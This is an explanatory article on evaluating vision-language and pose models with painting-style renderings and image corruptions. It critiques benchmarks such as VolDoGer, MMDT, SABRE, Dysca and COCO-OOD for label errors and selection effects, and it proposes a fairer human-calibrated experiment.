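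The oil painting of the kitchen could pass this comparison because it shows a table, a jug and cups, even if the third cup has become a pale smear. The stored answer would still be "three", so a model that correctly answers "two" would get no credit, while one that guesses "three" would. Redrawing can also add objects. Choi and colleagues give the example of a photograph with two cups whose redrawn version has four.

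The pipeline therefore has a second check, in which GPT-4o receives the painting, the question and the stored answer, and judges whether the answer still holds. If it does not, GPT-4o replaces it with a new answer based on the painting. GPT-4o also paraphrases the question so that a model trained on the data cannot simply memorise which wording goes with which answer.

Relabelling keeps the item but weakens the comparison. If the photograph shows three cups and the painting two, a difference in accuracy could come from the style or from two cups being easier to count than three. Discarding the item avoids this problem but may make the measured effect of style too small, because renderings lose small, half-hidden objects most often and the remaining questions are mostly about large, obvious ones. Testers who discard items should at least publish how many they discarded for each style.

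The automatic check is weakest at detecting missing objects, which is what the pipeline needs it to do. To detect that the third cup has gone, GPT-4o must not report a cup merely because a kitchen table is a likely place for one. Lan and colleagues tested this ability in newer models by replacing an expected object in a busy scene with an unexpected one, such as swapping a roll of tape in a warehouse for a bagel, and asking whether the original object was still visible. The correct answer was no, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 33% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. These rates exaggerate the weakness, because the team kept only cases that Gemini had failed and ran most of the models with reasoning switched off. But they are still a good reason not to rely on a VLM alone for the check.

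### How many answers survive?

VolDoGer lets researchers estimate how often redrawing a picture changes the answer. It covers image captioning, question answering and visual entailment, in which a model judges whether a statement about an image is true, false or undetermined. The photographs mostly show sports, and the whole dataset cost about \$1,800 to make. Choi and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions because the answers are less ambiguous, which rules out questions such as how many cups are in a picture.

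Each style has 340 test questions. The answer differed from the one for the photograph on 127 questions in the cartoon style, 134 in pencil and 130 in oil. Choi and colleagues checked these new answers by hand and found 26, 24 and 25 of them unacceptable, respectively.

If the remaining changes were right, redrawing altered the correct answer to between 101 and 110 questions per style, or about 30%. A model that never made a mistake would have scored only about 70% against the original answers. Some of the questions are subjective, such as whether a man is happy, so the true share of altered answers may be lower. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the description of the differences between photographs and redrawn images as generally marginal. Redrawing would probably alter the answers to a larger share of counting questions, since a yes-or-no answer can remain correct by luck.

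Relabelling repaired most of the damage. The new answers that are wrong make up 7% to 8% of each test set, so a perfect model would score at most about 93%. The real maximum may be lower because Choi and colleagues did not check the answers that GPT-4o left unchanged.

The relabelling also made the answers more predictable. Choi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mostly said "No" to subjective questions such as "Is the weather cold?". When they trained a small model on photographs, cartoons and pencil drawings, it answered 75.9% of the questions about oil paintings correctly, but only 55.7% of those about photographs. This is odd because the model had not trained on oil paintings, which are unlikely to be easier to interpret than photographs. It may have learned to say "No", which would work well on paintings if most of the stored answers there were "No".

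In Choi and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on photographs did worse on all three redrawn styles in every task. For example, a classifier with a CLIP encoder had 73.1% accuracy on visual entailment with photographs, but between 55.9% and 61.6% with the redrawn images. Choi and colleagues take these results as proof of a domain shift, but each redrawn set also has different labels, so the drop combines the effects of style and relabelling.

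Captioning has a similar problem. People wrote the captions for the photographs, while GPT-4o paraphrased them for the redrawn images. A captioner trained on photographs scored 44.7 on photographs but only 13.0 on oil paintings by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference captions. When trained on cartoons instead, the same captioner scored 42.5 on cartoons, about 31 on the other two redrawn styles and 21.6 on photographs. Its image encoder had already learned from photographs, so the low score on photographs is more likely due to the difference in wording than to trouble with the images.

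Choi and colleagues also tested the VLMs of the time without further training. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no questions that five of them answered correctly.

| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Pencil drawings | Oil paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 67.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.9 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 72.9 |
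| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.2 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 70.3 |

GPT-4o did better on every redrawn style than on photographs, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 9 to 14 points. GPT-4o had an unfair advantage because it had written or approved every answer for the redrawn images. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude 3 Sonnet improved too. Perhaps it did so because it also tends to say "No". LLaVA's drop may overstate the effect of style, because Choi and colleagues suspect that it had trained on the original questions about the photographs, which would have raised its score on photographs.

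### Adding people to the pipeline

In SABRE, a designer writes down what the test should measure, and GPT-5.4 turns this into detailed specifications with prompts, questions and answers. Image models generate and edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the surrogate model, then tries each question, and only those it gets wrong go to human reviewers, who check every item that enters the final set. Other models are therefore tested only on questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong.

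Lan and colleagues stress that this automatic filter measures difficulty and cannot show that an item is valid. In fact, it concentrates the invalid items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the candidates have a wrong stored answer, that Gemini answers 80% of the valid ones correctly, and that it never matches a wrong stored answer. The filter keeps 20% of the valid items, which is 19% of all candidates, along with the entire 5% that are broken:

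$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 21\%.$$

The share of broken items has risen from one in twenty to one in five. Without human review, a tester who applied this kind of filter to painting renderings would collect many in which the cup has vanished.

Reviewers compare the original and edited images side by side to check that the requested change is there and nothing else relevant has changed. For counting questions, they take the answer from the finished image and ignore the number in the prompt. They reject images in which parts are merged, malformed or too hidden to count.

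Reviewers can also repair part of a picture. They draw a box around the defect, and the program sends only that patch and a little of its surroundings to the image editor. It then blends the repaired patch $\tilde{P}$ into the original patch $P$ with a mask $A$ that fades out at the edges:

$$P^{\star} = A \odot \tilde{P} + (1 - A) \odot P,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This could solve the problem of the third cup, since a reviewer could have it repainted without touching the rest of the painting and keep "three" as the answer to both versions. The repair still has to match the surrounding brushwork, which Lan and colleagues had no reason to test.

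The main SABRE set contains 600 images and 1,000 questions, and six models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% across its four parts. Flaws in the generated images might be confusing the models, so Lan and colleagues made 20 counting items from real photographs with the same editing procedure. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6 of the 20 right, or 30%, compared with 26% on the generated images. They conclude that flaws in the generated images are not the main cause of the low scores.

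The evidence is weak because 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 12% and 54%. The real photographs also went through the editor, so the control shows only that starting from a generated image instead of a real one makes little difference. Traces of the editing itself could still be confusing the models.

### Is a painting rendering like a painting?

Artists often paint the important parts of a scene realistically and leave the rest vague, as Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues point out in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2021). Someone painting our kitchen would keep the third cup if it mattered. Style transfer treats every part of the photograph the same way. It also keeps the photographer's viewpoint and lighting, whereas a painter would choose their own.

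To find out whether the difference affects a model, Lin and colleagues trained small image classifiers to recognise materials such as fabric or glass, using photographs alone, photographs plus stylised photographs, or photographs plus real paintings. The stylised photographs came from SACL, a method that trains a separate model for each artist. They then tested the classifiers on noisy photographs and on photographs from another source. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last two rows, they filtered the finest detail out of the added images, a change that people hardly notice.

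| Added to the photographs | Noisy photographs | Photographs from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| Stylised photographs | 61.9 | 34.5 |
| Real paintings | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Stylised photographs, filtered | 45.8 | 36.9 |
| Real paintings, filtered | 45.0 | 41.2 |

Training on stylised photographs helped the classifier handle noise far more than training on real paintings did, but it made the classifier worse on new photographs, while real paintings made it better. Lin and colleagues attribute the harm to each stylised photograph showing the same scene as its original, so that the classifier trains on each viewpoint twice and overfits to it.

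They also conclude that stylised photographs protect against noise mainly through signals too fine for people to see, whereas paintings do so through visible features. The claim about stylised photographs is well supported, since filtering removed most of their 18-point gain. The claim about paintings is less certain, because although they lost only 5 points to the filter, that was about 80% of their 6-point gain, compared with 88% for the stylised photographs. In a second experiment with a smaller dataset of objects, however, the paintings kept their gain after filtering.

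For AdaIN and similar methods, the style image does not have to be a painting. Given enough data, restyling photographs with other photographs improved robustness about as much as restyling them with paintings. It mattered more that the style image differed from the photograph. Lin and colleagues also measured the distance between the Gram matrices of each stylised image and its original, and found that it did not correlate with robustness. A large style loss therefore does not reliably predict how much a rendering will affect a model.

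These results concern what classifiers learn from training on renderings, and a test set uses renderings differently. More direct evidence that generated paintings differ from human ones for a VLM comes from Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*. He computed CLIP embeddings for a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings and looked for the directions in which they varied most. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of a painting, $\mu$ the average embedding and $v_i$ one of these directions, the painting's coordinate is

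$$p_i(x) = \langle f(x) - \mu,\, v_i \rangle.$$

When Asperti plotted the first two coordinates, the human and AI-generated paintings largely separated, although the calculation used no information about who or what had made them. The separation held for several collections, generators and versions of CLIP, and it persisted after conversion to greyscale, cropping and strong reductions in resolution. Simple properties of the images explained little of it. Statistics that describe texture at many scales explained more, but only part.

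Asperti also altered AI-generated paintings to move them along the main direction. He moved one painting from 0.03 to 0.43 without changing any pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range, and people could hardly see the difference. CLIP is thus sensitive to features that a human reviewer would not notice, so a reviewer can confirm that all three cups are there but cannot rule out that invisible traces of the generator affect the model's answer.

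The AI-generated paintings in this study came from text prompts, so the finding is more relevant to VolDoGer, where DALL-E 3 also worked from text, than to methods that alter a photograph directly. The finding also does not show that CLIP is worse at recognising objects in generated paintings. The two groups lie fairly close together in the full embedding space, and a model could distinguish them and still recognise a cup in either.

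A tester can separate the effect of the program from the effect of the style by having the same program redraw each photograph as another photograph. If a model fails on the oil painting but not on the redrawn photograph, the program's traces alone are unlikely to be the reason. For AdaIN, restyling photographs with other photographs would serve the same purpose. This control takes little extra work, although the answers for the redrawn photographs need the same checks as those for the paintings.

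### Has the model already seen the generator's style?

A generator learns what an oil painting looks like from captioned images, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on parts of LAION, a dataset also used to train many CLIP models. When a tester prompts such a generator for an oil painting, the result resembles the images that web captions call oil paintings, and a web-trained VLM has learned from the same kind of images. So although the generated image is new, its style is probably among the most familiar to the VLM that the tester could have chosen.

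Rendering photographs as paintings therefore largely avoids sample contamination, but not domain contamination. Some sample contamination is still possible because VolDoGer starts from photographs in COCO and Flickr30k, two widely used public datasets, so a model may have trained on the scenes and the original questions. Newer models have probably also trained on generated paintings, since people have been posting them online for years.

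Because the styles are familiar, both good and bad scores are hard to interpret. As with sketches, a good score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a style it has never seen. A model that scores badly has failed on a familiar style, and the cause may be traces left by the generator, an object lost in the rendering or a wrong label. The combination of content and style, such as a modern warehouse in the manner of an old master, may still be new to the model. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP can partly combine objects and styles that it learned separately, so a rendering can at least test that ability.

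Choosing the style image by hand gives the tester more control. With AdaIN or the method of Gatys and colleagues, the style can come from a single painting, including one that an artist made for the test and never put online. The style then no longer depends on what a generator has learned about typical oil paintings. But the painting would still have strokes, colours and textures much like those in paintings on the web, and the encoder and decoder would still leave traces in the output image.

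## Do painting renderings lower accuracy more than corruptions do?

Published comparisons disagree. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that corruptions lowered the accuracy of vision-language models more than painting renderings did. *SDPose* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for models that locate people's joints in a picture. The two papers used different corruptions, painting methods and tasks, and neither measured how hard its corrupted photographs were for people.

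### MMDT's images and questions

One part of MMDT, a benchmark for the safety and reliability of multimodal models, covers OOD images. Xu and colleagues reasoned that web-scale training leaves few natural images outside the training domain, so they altered photographs from COCO instead. They applied three corruptions from ImageNet-C (zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation) at severity 3 of 5. They also used InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-based editor from 2023, to redo each photograph in the style of Van Gogh, as an oil painting or as a watercolour.

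The questions cover four tasks: recognising objects, counting them, judging their relative positions and naming attributes such as colour. Each task has 240 of the 960 question-answer pairs, or about 40 for each type of alteration. Every model also answered the same questions about the unaltered photographs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

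GPT-4o did best, averaging 51.7% on the altered images and 61.5% on the originals. It lost 9.8 points, or 16% of its original accuracy. The loss was 11.9 points for corruptions and 7.7 for styles. The other six models also lost more accuracy on corruptions than on styles, although for LLaVA the difference was only 0.1 points.

### Questions that had fooled other models

Xu and colleagues first ran three open models (versions of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL) as surrogates on a larger pool of questions. They kept questions that a surrogate had answered correctly for the original photograph but incorrectly for the altered one. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over models, for the surrogates on the whole pool and for the seven tested models on the selected questions.

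| Alteration | Surrogates, whole pool | Tested models, selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Van Gogh | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Pixelation | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| Oil painting | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Watercolour | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| All three corruptions | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| All three styles | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The losses on the selected questions are more than three times as large. Selection is the obvious cause, but it may not explain the whole increase because the two columns come from different models. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4o's 16% how much accuracy it would lose on ordinary questions about paintings or blurry photographs.

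In principle, this kind of selection can also distort the comparison between alterations. Suppose noise turns 40 of the surrogates' correct answers into wrong ones, and blur does so for 120. If the final test includes 40 of each kind, and a new model shares half of the surrogates' failures on each, its accuracy will fall by the same amount on both, even though blur caused three times as many failures in the pool.

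In MMDT, the six alterations rank in the same order in both columns, so selection did not reverse the result. Mild alterations may have kept their low rank because many of the failures they caused were close to random. Watercolours, for example, lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the whole pool, and its accuracy on counting and spatial questions rose slightly. LLaVA must have gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost, and other models are unlikely to repeat such accidental errors.

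The choice of corruptions had a larger effect on the comparison. Without zoom blur, the average loss from corruptions falls from 13.3 to 9.4 points, almost the same as the 9.2 points for styles. The Van Gogh style lowered accuracy more than either of the remaining corruptions. If the benchmark had used a change in brightness instead of zoom blur, paintings might have lowered accuracy more than corruptions did.

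Some of the accuracy lost to zoom blur came from refusals rather than failures of perception. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's score of 0% when counting objects in zoom-blurred photographs to its refusal to answer some questions about heavily distorted images.

Chance could also explain the results for individual models. The corruption and style halves of the test contain 480 questions each, about different photographs. If 30% of a model's answers change between right and wrong when an image is altered, the difference between its two accuracy losses has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GPT-4o's difference was 4.1 points. Seven models with the same tendency are better evidence than one, but they all answered the same questions, so an unlucky choice would affect them all.

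### Paintings and attribute questions

The average over tasks hides an exception. The next table gives the accuracy loss on the selected questions for each task, again in points and averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Corruptions | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 16.3 | 12.4 |
| Counting | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Relative positions | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Attributes | 12.4 | 15.0 |

Painting hardly affected accuracy on questions about relative positions, presumably because the editor left the scene's layout unchanged. The losses in counting look moderate because the models answered only about a third of the counting questions correctly even on the original photographs. Relative to that baseline, corruptions lowered accuracy by 45% and styles by 24%. Xu and colleagues suggest that small objects become harder to recognise in the altered images.

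Attributes are the only task in which styles lowered accuracy more than corruptions did. The Van Gogh style was especially damaging, lowering InternVL2's accuracy from 70.0% to 27.5% and GPT-4V's from 82.5% to 47.5%. The models may have trouble seeing colours and materials through heavy brushwork, but the image editor may also have changed them. If it paints a red bus orange, the stored answer is no longer correct. Noise and pixelation are much less likely to cause this problem.

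Xu and colleagues say in general terms that they verified their data manually, but they do not report how many renderings changed the correct answer. The number could be considerable. In VolDoGer, redrawing changed about 30% of the yes-or-no answers, although its method gave the generator only a description of the photograph. If wrong labels inflated the losses from painting, the true effect of the styles was smaller than 9.2 points, and correcting the labels would strengthen MMDT's conclusion that corruptions did more damage.

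### Selection in the opposite direction

*Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of questions matters. The team generated test images with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts that each combined a subject, an attribute, a background and one of 51 styles, such as watercolour, line sketch or pixel art. Because the prompt specifies what the picture should contain, a program can write the questions and answers without a human annotator. The benchmark covers 20 kinds of perception, from recognising animals to reading facial expressions, and the team tested 26 models on it.

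Corruption had almost no effect on accuracy. The largest loss was 1.3 points, and some models gained up to 1.6. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points, compared with 11.9 in MMDT.

The two benchmarks were filtered in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues kept questions that models had failed after an alteration. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the six best models answered wrongly, because almost all of these turned out to have faulty images or answers. They also left out corruptions so strong that people could no longer judge the content or style. These exclusions are sensible because they help keep the labels correct, but they leave easy questions about mildly damaged pictures. GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on a random sample of questions is probably between the two figures.

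*Dysca* does not give a corresponding loss for styles. Zhang and colleagues measure sensitivity to style by the variance of a model's scores $S_i$ over the 51 styles:

$$SC = \frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}(S_i - \bar{S})^2.$$

For GPT-4o this variance is 1.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That looks negligible, but it could conceal a large difference between photographs and everything else. In an invented extreme case, a model scores 90 on a single photographic style and 80 on each of the other 50. The average is about 80.2, and the variance is

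$$\frac{(90-80.2)^2 + 50\,(80-80.2)^2}{51} \approx 1.9.$$

The model loses ten points whenever the picture is not a photograph, yet its variance across styles equals GPT-4o's. With several photographic styles in the set, the same loss would produce a larger variance, so the real loss is probably smaller. We still cannot tell which shift was worse by comparing a variance with the loss from corruption.

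### Finding joints in paintings

Liang and colleagues compared painting renderings and corruptions of the same photographs, without filtering by model failures. Their COCO-OOD benchmark uses altered versions of the photographs in COCO's validation set. It tests pose estimation, in which a model marks the positions of 17 points on a person, such as the eyes, elbows and knees.

Two older style-transfer programs made the paintings. StyTR2 redrew the photographs in the style of Monet, and CycleGAN redrew them as ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). Liang and colleagues also made colour sketches with a newer image editor, but left them out of the scoring because the editor sometimes moved parts of the picture slightly. For the corrupted version, each image received one of 13 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, chosen at random, at severity 3.

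The score depends on how far each predicted point lies from the correct one. If $d_i$ is the distance for point $i$, $s$ the size of the person, $k_i$ a tolerance for that type of point and $n$ the number of visible points, the similarity between prediction and label is

$$\text{OKS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2s^2k_i^2}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that is off by exactly $s k_i$ at every point scores 0.61. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over ten similarity thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, where a prediction is correct if its similarity exceeds the threshold. The table gives AP for SDPose, the team's own model, and for two versions of Sapiens, a family of models designed for images of people.

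| Model | Photographs | Monet | Ukiyo-e | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens-1B | 82.1 | 58.8 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| Sapiens-2B | 82.2 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
| SDPose | 81.2 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 70.1 |

All three models lost more accuracy on painting renderings than on corruptions. Sapiens-2B lost 22.6 points on Monet renderings, 19.9 on ukiyo-e renderings and 11.9 on corruptions.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this. Three people marked the joints again on 100 of the painted images, and their marks had an average similarity of 0.89 to the original labels. They also agreed 96% of the time on whether a point could be placed. But the 0.89 is a similarity, not an AP, so we can't subtract a model's score from it. Liang and colleagues did not repeat this on corrupted photographs or on the originals, so we don't know whether people would also find the paintings harder.

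As in MMDT, the result depends on the task. Liang and colleagues also tested versions of the models that mark 133 points, 68 of them on the face. On faces, Sapiens-2B scored 91.2 in ordinary photographs, 58.4 in Monet images, 59.9 in ukiyo-e and 58.0 in corrupted photographs, so paintings were no harder than corruptions. This makes sense because a blur or coarse pixels can erase the corner of a mouth while leaving the position of a knee clear.

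### Why the two comparisons conflict

Zoom blur accounts for a third of MMDT's corrupted questions but only about one in 13 of the corrupted images in COCO-OOD. The other COCO-OOD corruptions include JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast, which often don't harm recognition. This difference alone could reverse which of the two shifts lowers accuracy more, since MMDT's corruptions and styles lower it about equally when zoom blur is excluded.

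The tasks also differ in how precise a model must be. A model can answer many MMDT questions by roughly recognising an object, but AP falls when a predicted elbow is slightly out of place. Monet-style brushwork could therefore ruin a pose estimate while leaving the person recognisable. The painting programs differ too, and neither study matches the strength of StyTR2's Monet renderings to that of InstructPix2Pix's watercolours.

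The models' training may also be a reason. SDPose is built on Stable Diffusion 2, which had learned from captioned web images before Liang and colleagues trained it on COCO. It scored about the same as Sapiens-2B on corrupted photographs but 4.4 points higher on the Monet images. SDPose scored 6.1 points lower on the Monet images than on the corrupted photographs, while Sapiens-2B scored 10.7 points lower.

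To test how much pretraining contributed, Liang and colleagues trained a version of their model from scratch. Its AP was 74.9 on photographs and 52.7 on the Monet images, a loss of 22.2 points. The corresponding pretrained version fell from 81.3 to 63.5, a loss of 17.8. Pretraining evidently helped with paintings, plausibly because web data contains many of them, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from the effects of the other images or of learning to generate pictures. The results still suggest that which shift lowers accuracy more depends partly on the training data. A model trained on many paintings and few blurred photographs may lose more accuracy on corruptions, while the opposite may hold for a model trained mainly on photographs of people.

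### Detecting errors on MMDT's images

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MMDT's images in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* to test whether wrong answers can be detected from a model's internal state. Their version contains 1,300 yes-or-no questions, so it differs from the published set of 960.

Before a model outputs a token, its last layer turns an internal vector into a score for every possible token. Huang and colleagues treat each component of this vector as evidence for or against each token. They call the uncertainty "conflict" when strong evidence points both ways, and "ignorance" when the model has little evidence to rule tokens out. If $w_j$ is the total evidence against token $j$, ignorance is

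$$\text{IG} = \sum_j \exp(-w_j),$$

which is large when most of the $w_j$ are small. The method averages this value over all tokens in the answer. It needs access to the model's internal vectors, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

On the OOD questions, ignorance scores separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.948 across four models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.694.

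This result should be treated with caution because three models did worse on yes-or-no questions than guessing, which would get about 50% right. Qwen2.5-VL got 27.2%, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny 34.6% and InternVL2.5 45.6%, while a fourth model, MoF, got 73.1%. The scoring may explain the low results, because it marks an answer as correct only if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answer. A full sentence that begins with "Yes" could fail this test when the reference is just "Yes". The uncertainty score might then partly detect long answers instead of wrong ones.

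The figures for Qwen2.5-VL are also hard to reconcile. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.701. An AUROC that high means the score ranks almost every pair correctly. With this many questions and this share of correct answers, the area under the precision-recall curve should then be above 0.95, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

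The published averages combine corruptions and styles into one OOD category, so even if the method works as well as reported, we can't tell from them which of the two makes models less certain. Separate results would be interesting because a model that has low confidence in its wrong answers on paintings is easier to use safely than one that has high confidence in them.

### Image generators on art and manga

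Human-made art avoids the problems of automatic rendering but makes the comparison with photographs harder. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested segmentation on DRAM, a set of paintings, and Manga109, a set of Japanese comics. In segmentation, a model receives a description of an object and must mark which pixels belong to it. They asked image generators to paint the object white and everything else black, then converted the result to a mask with the same fixed procedure for every model.

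The score below is the area of overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined area, averaged over images and shown as a percentage. ReasonSeg pairs photographs with descriptions that require some reasoning to identify the object. The first two rows are specialist systems, and the others are general image generators.

| Model | ReasonSeg | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|
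| SAM3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 |

Di and colleagues conclude that image generators are often more robust than specialists when the style changes. Their results support this for Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, which did best on both paintings and manga. GPT-Image-2 beat the specialists on manga, but it did not beat the better specialist on paintings. Most of the other generators did worse than the specialists on paintings.

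The team argues that leaked training data is an unlikely explanation because few training sets contain segmentation masks for manga. This is a good reason to doubt that the generators learned the answers, but it does not rule out domain contamination, since a generator can learn what manga looks like just by being trained to draw it.

Every model in the table scored higher on paintings than on ReasonSeg. The ReasonSeg descriptions are deliberately difficult, so these scores don't show that paintings are easier to perceive than photographs. Differences between questions can also distort comparisons when a benchmark reports only a loss in accuracy, though the problem is less obvious there.

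The study also leaves the comparison with corruptions open, because none of its 11 test sets consists of corrupted photographs. It included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples of VLMs that answer in text, but tested them only on counting, and the counting test did not use the paintings or manga.

### Comparing losses at equal difficulty

A larger loss in accuracy does not show that a model is worse at handling the alteration, even when the photographs and questions are the same. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on the original photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the model and a group of people on the altered versions.

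| Invented example | Model | People | Model's loss from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 80% | 88% | 10 points |
| Noisy photographs | 72% | 70% | 18 points |

Noise lowers the model's accuracy more than painting renderings do, but the larger drop doesn't by itself show that noise is the model's greater weakness. People do slightly worse than the model on the noisy photographs, which suggests that the noise has erased much of what anyone would need to answer. The model does worse than people only on the paintings, so they are the better place to start for a developer who wants the model to see what people see.

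The human score on the original photographs also matters. Let $m_0$ and $h_0$ be the accuracy of the model and of people on the originals, and $m_s$ and $h_s$ their accuracy on altered images. The model's extra loss is

$$D = (m_0 - m_s) - (h_0 - h_s).$$

If people get 94% on the originals, they lose 6 points on paintings and 24 on noise, so the model loses 4 points more than people do on paintings and 6 points less on noise. But if people get 98% on the originals, they lose 10 points on paintings, the same as the model. The model then trails people by 8 points on both the originals and the paintings, so the painted style does not cause the gap.

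Human scores can also change how we interpret real data. On the geometric shapes distortion in LAION-C, the best model was twice as accurate as the best human participant, so a large drop in the model's accuracy there would not be evidence that it perceived the images worse than people did.

Subtracting losses becomes unreliable when scores are near 100% or near chance, where they have little room to move. It is better to vary the strength of each alteration and compare the model's scores at points where people do equally well. This invented example extends the previous one, with all figures in percent:

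| Strength | Noise, people | Noise, model | Painting, people | Painting, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 94 | 88 | 93 | 86 |
| Medium | 86 | 82 | 88 | 80 |
| Strong | 70 | 72 | 79 | 66 |

People get 88% on medium-strength paintings, where the model gets 80%. For noise, human accuracy reaches 88% a quarter of the way from the medium to the weak setting, where interpolation puts the model at $82 + 0.25 \times 6 = 83.5\%$. So when both alterations are equally hard for people, painting lowers the model's accuracy by 3.5 points more than noise does. This calculation doesn't rely on the labels "medium" and "severity 3", which don't mean the same thing for corruptions and paintings.

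### A fairer experiment

A tester could choose photographs and questions at random before running any model on them. The test would include each photograph unaltered, and also with each corruption and in each painting style at several strengths. Asking the same questions about every version would remove the differences between items that affect MMDT, and random selection would avoid inflating the accuracy losses.

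The strength of noise or blur is easy to vary. For paintings, the tester could change the weight of the style loss or the amount of noise in diffusion image-to-image, but both settings can also change the content, so people would have to check whether the original answer is still correct for every rendering. If it is wrong for one version, the tester should remove the question from all versions so that every set has the same questions. The test should also include photographs redrawn as photographs, to control for traces left by the rendering program.

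The human participants should also answer the questions about the originals, but each participant should see only one version of a given scene, because someone who has counted the cups in a clear photograph can remember the answer when the painting appears. Models that keep no memory between questions do not have this problem, but their prompts should use the same wording for every version, since mentioning a painting might help them.

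The results should list every corruption and style separately, as the average can depend on a single member such as zoom blur. The sample must also be large enough to detect realistic differences. Suppose a share $d$ of the questions has a correct answer in one version and a wrong one in the other, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. The required number of questions is approximately

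$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $d = 0.3$ and a difference of 4 points, this gives about 1,500 questions. Each question would have seven versions: the original, one corruption at three strengths, and one style at three strengths. If one person answered each version of each question, the experiment would need about 10,500 human answers, slightly fewer than in the LAION-C experiment.

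## What do style shifts reveal about how the models perceive?

Redrawing a photograph of a cat as a painting changes the texture of the fur, the colours and the fine detail, but keeps the outline of the cat and the layout of the room. If a model still answers "cat", it may have recognised the outline, which is what people mostly rely on. If it fails, it may have needed the texture of real fur. Neither conclusion is safe on its own. For example, the painting may also keep a sofa and a food bowl, and a model could answer "cat" from these without recognising the animal.

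In MMDT, the painting style hurt performance far more on questions about attributes than on questions about positions, as one would expect if it leaves the layout unchanged. But a score on paintings doesn't show which features a model used. To find out, researchers have made images in which different features suggest different answers.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to give an image of a cat the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. They then classified the image with a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of image classifier at the time. The model assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, shared about 0.1%.

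The full test contains 1,280 such images from 16 classes, each combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape class nor the texture class. A model that guesses at random has a shape bias of about 50%, because it picks the two classes equally often.

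People classified the images mainly by shape, and the networks mainly by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture in 70–80% of trials, a shape bias of 20–30%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which AdaIN gives each ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, so the network learned to classify by shape. The architecture could already use shape, but texture was good enough for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs.

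### Shape bias in vision-language models

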